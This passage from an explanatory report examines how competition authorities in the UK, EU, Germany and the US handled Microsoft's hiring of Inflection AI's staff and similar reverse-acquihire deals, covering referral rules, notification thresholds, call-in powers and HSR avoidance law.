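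"Talent hoarding" is a more plausible concern. In *Startup Acquisitions*, Benkert, Letina and Liu (2023) considered two competing companies and a start-up that competes with neither. Each company may take over the start-up's team mainly to keep it from the other, even when the team is not worth the price. The team's members then end up where they are less useful, which can leave consumers worse off, and the members' new jobs may be less secure.

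This theory does not require the start-up to be a competitor, so the CMA's reason for clearing the deal does not refute it. Testing it would require knowing whether another large company wanted Inflection's team and whether Microsoft had productive work for it. Microsoft put Suleyman in charge of Copilot, Bing and Edge, which does not look like hoarding. No published evidence shows that Microsoft wanted to keep the team from other companies, but the CMA redacted two of Microsoft's motives, so outsiders cannot rule this out.

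Microsoft argued that the movement of staff between companies creates competition. It gave the CMA several examples of AI teams moving between established companies and new start-ups that then grew into strong competitors. This is a fair point about the industry, but in this case the team moved from a start-up to one of the world's largest companies.

The Federation of American Scientists, a US policy organisation, has raised a longer-term worry about reverse acquihires. People join risky start-ups partly in the hope of a large payout, and those who get one often use it to found their own companies. If reverse acquihires make such payouts rarer, more people may choose safe jobs at dominant companies, and investors may have less reason to fund start-ups. Any serious damage would come from many such deals. This deal alone was unlikely to deter many people, because Inflection's investors reportedly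 made a modest profit and most of its staff got jobs at Microsoft. It may even have reassured investors that they could recover their money from a start-up without a working business model.

The CMA might have struggled to act on these theories anyway. It can only intervene over harm in a UK market for goods or services, and Inflection was a Californian company.

### Inflection and its former staff since the deal

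About 70 people moved to Microsoft, according to VentureBeat. Inflection then withdrew Pi from the messaging apps and limited free use. White told Axios for *Inflection caps its Pi chatbot amid enterprise pivot* (2024) that the limit would reduce the company's use of chips without affecting too many people, since some users were sending many messages a minute for hours at a time. By March 2025, White was focusing more on practical tools for businesses and less on "chasing superintelligence", according to Tech Brew's *Inflection's CEO on how the startup has pivoted in the past year* (2025).

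In July 2026, Inflection AI (2026) announced the launch of another consumer product, Pi Journeys, which is meant to help people through changes such as becoming a parent or switching careers. Pi was still running, with improved voice and memory and new tools for reminders and shopping. The company said its products used "custom fine-tuned models", which leaves open whether it still trains its own foundation models or adapts other companies'.

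Consumers therefore kept Pi, which ACM might have feared they would lose, but they lost whatever the original team would have built next at Inflection. Inflection made its 2024 cutbacks after Microsoft had hired nearly everyone who developed Pi, so the cutbacks do not prove the CMA right about Inflection's prospects either. Nobody can observe how the company would have done if those people had stayed.

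Abhijith M B (2026) reported in *Really, really nervous* that Suleyman was still chief executive of Microsoft AI in November 2026. The company was also building its own frontier models (models among the most capable available). Ali Farhadi, the head of the Superintelligence team responsible for them, described a long-term mission of "self-sufficiency" in an interview with Foley (2026) for *Microsoft 2.5*. If the former Inflection staff helped Microsoft become a stronger developer in its own right, the deal may have added some competition in foundation models. But Suleyman's position and the existence of Microsoft's models are not evidence of what the rest of the team contributed.

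## Whether regulators can reach deals outside their notification rules

The CMA could review Microsoft's deal with Inflection because UK law gives it wide discretion over how to measure a merger's size. The European Commission and the Bundeskartellamt, which have less discretion, both considered the deal a merger, but it did not meet their thresholds. In the United States, Microsoft's reported payment was large enough to meet the notification threshold, but neither company filed a notice, and it is unclear whether the law required one.

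### The referral requests to the European Commission

The Commission's only route to the deal was an Article 22 referral from a member state. EU legislators wrote the article for states that had no merger control. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illumina Grail*, lawyers called it the "Dutch clause" because the Netherlands was then one of those states. Once most member states had adopted merger laws, the Commission discouraged them from referring mergers they could not review themselves.

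In March 2021 the Commission reversed that policy. It was worried that a large company could buy a start-up that earned almost nothing but might become an important competitor, especially in technology or pharmaceuticals, without any European authority examining the purchase. Under its new guidance, the Commission would accept referrals even from states with no power over the merger, particularly if the price was high compared with the start-up's revenue, as it was with Inflection.

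The Commission questioned both companies before inviting referrals of the Inflection deal in July 2024. It received seven requests and had until 19 September to decide whether to accept them.

The policy was already in legal trouble. In March 2024 Nicholas Emiliou, an advocate general advising the EU's Court of Justice on the Illumina/Grail case, had argued that it let the Commission review "almost any concentration, occurring anywhere in the world", even long after the companies had completed it.

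### The Illumina/Grail judgment

Grail was developing tests to detect cancer early and had no turnover anywhere when Illumina agreed to buy it. France referred the purchase to the Commission, and five other countries joined the request. The Commission accepted the referral in April 2021, but Illumina completed the purchase that August, before the review ended. The Commission then prohibited the merger, fined Illumina about €432 million and ordered it to dispose of Grail.

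On 3 September 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that the Commission never had the power to investigate. A state with its own merger control law can refer only mergers that it could review under that law. The Court refused to treat Article 22 as a "corrective mechanism" for mergers below national thresholds, even those that might significantly affect competition. It stressed that companies must be able to work out easily whether a deal needs review, which authority will review it and when to expect a decision.

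Three days after the judgment, the European Commission cancelled the prohibition, the fine and its other decisions in the case (*Commission decision withdrawing decisions in cases M.10188*, 2024). Illumina had already spun Grail off as a separate company ten weeks before the judgment.

The ruling also ended the Inflection referrals. ACM, for example, had no power to review mergers below the Dutch thresholds. All seven states withdrew their requests after consulting the European Commission. On 18 September, one day before its deadline, the Commission announced that it would take no decision.

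### The German threshold

The Bundeskartellamt then had to decide whether it could review the deal alone. Germany created its €400 million deal-value threshold for companies like Inflection, whose value far exceeds their turnover.

Microsoft's deal met the price threshold for German merger control, but the target must also have substantial operations in Germany. The Bundeskartellamt concluded that Inflection's were too small, based on the number of people using Pi there. Its announcement did not include that number or the number that would have been enough.

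Mundt, the authority's president, responded with two proposals, which Noerr described in December 2024. One was to lower the threshold to €300 million, which would have made no difference in this case because the price was already high enough. The other was to count a company's potential or future operations in Germany. This might have brought the Inflection deal under the notification rules, but companies would have to predict a start-up's German business before they knew whether to notify. Noerr warned that this change could make a clear threshold less predictable.

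### Call-in powers

ACM instead wanted a "call-in power" that would let it demand review of individual mergers below its thresholds. Companies would have to notify only the small mergers that ACM thought might cause problems. Because ACM would then have power over those mergers under Dutch law, it could also refer them to the Commission.

Mundt was sceptical of call-in powers because, in his view, they create the legal uncertainty that merger control normally tries to avoid. A few days after the judgment, Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, acknowledged that lower turnover thresholds, a deal-value threshold or a call-in power for the Commission would each make the rules less certain or add paperwork. But the Commission had considered more than 100 small deals in three years under its old policy, and she thought the effort worthwhile.

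An authority may call in an acquihire after the employees have settled into their new jobs, which makes the review disruptive and a remedy difficult. But if authorities cannot call in deals outside their notification rules, one like Microsoft's can escape review in most of Europe, however much harm it might do. A short deadline for calling in deals, such as the CMA's four-month limit, would reduce the uncertainty.

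Several EU states, including Italy and Sweden, already have call-in powers. According to Weil's *Catch me if you can*, the Commission responded to the Illumina/Grail judgment by encouraging referrals based on these powers. WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* notes that the outgoing head of the Commission's competition department reportedly said in August 2025 that the Commission was encouraging states to refer acquihires in particular.

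The main test of this approach is Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an AI start-up with negligible revenue. Italy's authority can call in a merger below its turnover thresholds if it finds "concrete risks for competition" and certain other conditions are met, according to Commission text published by EU Reporter. The authority called in the Run:ai purchase and referred it to the Commission. The Commission accepted the referral on 31 October 2024, eight weeks after the Illumina/Grail judgment, and later cleared the merger.

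Nvidia sued anyway, asking the EU's General Court to annul the decision to accept the referral. In a filing quoted in Silicon UK's *Nvidia Sues EU For Investigating Run:ai Acquisition*, it argued that the decision broke the Illumina/Grail ruling because it relied on "loosely defined, ex post, discretionary call-in powers". The Commission can reply that Italy, unlike the states in the Grail case, had the power to review the merger under its own law. That satisfies the rule in Grail, but it does not fully answer the Court of Justice's concern about predictability, since Nvidia could not have known in advance that Italy would use its power.

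Nine countries, including Italy and the Netherlands, got permission to support the Commission, and a US technology lobby group joined Nvidia's side (Boyce and Crofts, 2025, *Nvidia gets backing from Chamber of Progress in EU court battle*). At a hearing in March 2026, the judges asked why Nvidia had not challenged the call-in in the Italian courts (Boyce, 2026, *Nvidia quizzed by EU judges on why it didn't appeal Italian call-in*). The case was still undecided in July, when Goodwin expected a judgment later in the year (Goodwin, 2026, *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update*).

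National authorities can also treat a merger below the thresholds as an abuse of a dominant position, as the Court of Justice confirmed in the 2023 Towercast case. They must show that the buyer was dominant before the merger, which would have been difficult in the Inflection case because Copilot's own share of chatbot visits was small. An authority would probably have had to count ChatGPT's share as Microsoft's or find a different market in which Microsoft was dominant.

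The UK widened its rules in January 2025, adding a third size test for mergers involving a large company that already has a high share of supply. The CMA can now review such a merger even if the two companies don't compete with each other. In a future case like Inflection's, the CMA might not have to answer Microsoft's objection that a team of engineers has no market share to add.

### The US inquiry into the Inflection deal

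In June 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), then led by Lina Khan, was investigating the deal. The agency had subpoenaed Microsoft and Inflection for documents going back two years, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft's Not-Acquisition of Inflection Draws Antitrust Concerns*. It wanted to know whether Microsoft had designed the deal to gain control of Inflection without an FTC review.

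Ted Shelton, an Inflection executive, denied that Microsoft owned the company and told the newspaper that "Microsoft has no investment in our company". His statement is hard to reconcile with reports that Microsoft helped lead Inflection's 2023 funding round. It also left open whether Microsoft had gained control other than by owning shares.

The FTC had published no findings by May 2026, according to *When a Mass Resignation Becomes a Merger* (Fridman, 2026), an article in the University of Chicago Law Review. However, the agency continued a much broader investigation of Microsoft after Andrew Ferguson replaced Khan in 2025. *Trump's FTC moves ahead with broad Microsoft antitrust probe* (Nylen, Sisco and Bass, 2025) described questions about software licensing, data centres and Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, but did not mention Inflection.

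### Whether Microsoft had to report the deal

The Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act applies to acquisitions of voting securities, of assets, and of interests in non-corporate businesses such as partnerships. Microsoft did not buy Inflection's shares in the March 2024 deal, so whether the Act covered the deal depends on whether Microsoft acquired assets.

Microsoft would argue that the deal was not an acquisition. Its licence was non-exclusive, so Inflection kept the right to license its technology to others. An exclusive licence can resemble a sale because the owner gives up that right. A company also does not own its employees, who can resign and work elsewhere.

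Fridman argues that this overlooks a start-up's most valuable assets, its know-how and business information, which move with its staff. US authorities have usually focused on tangible assets such as machinery and land, but Fridman sees "a reasonably strong legal basis" for including some intangible ones. Fridman would consider how much the buyer paid, how many people moved and whether the buyer took over the start-up's previous work to separate an acquisition from ordinary hiring.

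The Inflection deal would score highly on all three if the CMA was right that Microsoft continued Inflection's consumer AI work. But the CMA applied a broader British concept, the "enterprise", and an American court might not accept that employees' knowledge is an asset that Inflection sold. Goodwin's lawyers say the question is unsettled.

The FTC also has a rule against avoidance. If companies use a transaction or other device "for the purpose of avoiding the obligation to comply" with the Act, the agency disregards the device and applies the Act to the deal's substance. To apply this rule to Microsoft, the FTC would have to prove both that Microsoft intended to avoid the Act and that the deal was in substance an acquisition the Act covers. The second requirement again raises the question of whether know-how is an asset.

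Canon's purchase of a Toshiba subsidiary is a recent example of the rule in use. Toshiba sold the subsidiary's voting shares to a specially created company for $900, while Canon paid $6 billion for a single non-voting share and waited to take full control. The FTC alleged that this was a scheme to avoid notification, and in 2019 the two companies agreed to pay $5 million to settle. That case was easier than Inflection's because Canon was plainly buying the whole subsidiary. Most other avoidance cases have also ended in settlements, so courts have said little about what the rule means.

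Microsoft's purpose could also be difficult to prove. Microsoft told the CMA that it had no use for a second chatbot, which would be a commercial reason not to buy the company. Fridman suggests that if a licence merely disguises an acquisition, its fee should be close to the price of the whole company, less the expected cost of a regulatory review. Investors had valued Inflection at more than $4 billion in 2023, and Microsoft reportedly paid less than a sixth of that. This is some evidence against a disguised purchase, although the 2023 valuation may have been far too high by March 2024, and the payment does not include what Microsoft promised the staff.

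### Challenging a deal that nobody reported

The HSR Act determines which deals companies must report, not which are legal. The Clayton Act prohibits buying shares or "any part of the assets" of a company if this may substantially lessen competition. WilmerHale's lawyers note that US agencies can challenge a deal under that Act even if the companies did not have to report it.

An FTC challenge to the deal could still be difficult. The agency would have to show that Microsoft had acquired assets and that the deal was likely to harm competition. The CMA's clearance does not bind an American court, but the FTC would need evidence that Inflection was a stronger competitor than the CMA believed. The older Sherman Act does not require an acquisition, but it would require proof of monopolisation or an unreasonable agreement in restraint of trade, which may be even harder to establish here.

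Even a successful challenge might achieve little. A court could cancel the licence, but it could hardly order 70 people to return to Inflection, which has since changed its business. The case for reporting such deals in advance is therefore strongest when the buyer mainly wants the staff.

### US policy in 2026

US regulators began to speak more openly about acquihires in January 2026. On the 15th, FTC commissioner Mark Meador warned companies against using "creative deal structures" to avoid notification, according to Bloomberg Law's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026). He also raised the concern about talent hoarding.

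The next day Ferguson said the FTC was starting to examine acquihires "to make sure they are not an attempt to get around" merger review. He did not think a single rule could define which ones companies must report, but said the agency might issue guidance in the coming months.

FTC chairman Ferguson partly blamed the previous administration because he believed its hostility to acquisitions had encouraged companies to find alternatives. In a June interview with MLex (2026), he told companies, "You don't need to do this anymore." He said the agency might still block an illegal deal but would not delay a legal one.

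In a February letter to the FTC and the Justice Department, Democratic senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026) called several recent deals "de facto mergers" and cited Microsoft's agreement with Inflection as an early example. They argued that large technology companies were trying to escape scrutiny while buying up talent and technology, and that this could raise prices and slow innovation. They wanted the agencies to block or reverse any deals that broke the law, whereas Ferguson hoped that a fairer review process would give companies less reason to avoid it.

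Ferguson's explanation fits the timing of the Inflection deal, which Microsoft made while Khan led the FTC, better than that of later deals. The senators listed three more such deals made between June and December 2025, when Ferguson was in charge. Companies may not yet have trusted the new leadership, but they also have reasons to prefer this structure under any administration. They can hire the people they want without a 30-day wait, and without taking on the start-up's liabilities or unwanted assets.

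The FTC's warnings sharpened in March. One official said that failing to file for mass hirings in high-value deals could violate both the HSR and Clayton Acts (Kowarski, 2026). A week later, the agency's top antitrust official said that reverse acquihires appeared designed solely to avoid reporting requirements (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*). If the FTC could prove that a particular deal had this purpose, it would establish the intent that the avoidance rule requires.

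By June the agency had become better at finding out about these deals early, Ferguson told MLex, but the companies still thought "they don't have to file with us at all". Goodwin's July review found that US authorities had not yet taken enforcement action against any of them, and the possible guidance had still not appeared.

The Justice Department may be the first to test the question. In September 2026 the New York Times reported that the department was investigating whether Nvidia had structured a deal with the chip start-up Groq to avoid antitrust review. As with Inflection, the deal combined a non-exclusive licence with the hiring of senior staff. Nvidia defended it as an example of the American system promoting innovation. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* that this did not address why the company had chosen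 that structure. Reuters reported in *DOJ probes Nvidia's licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) that the department could seek a fine but was unlikely to try to undo the deal. If Nvidia settles, as most companies accused of avoidance have done, the courts will still not have decided whether hiring a team and licensing its technology is an acquisition of assets.
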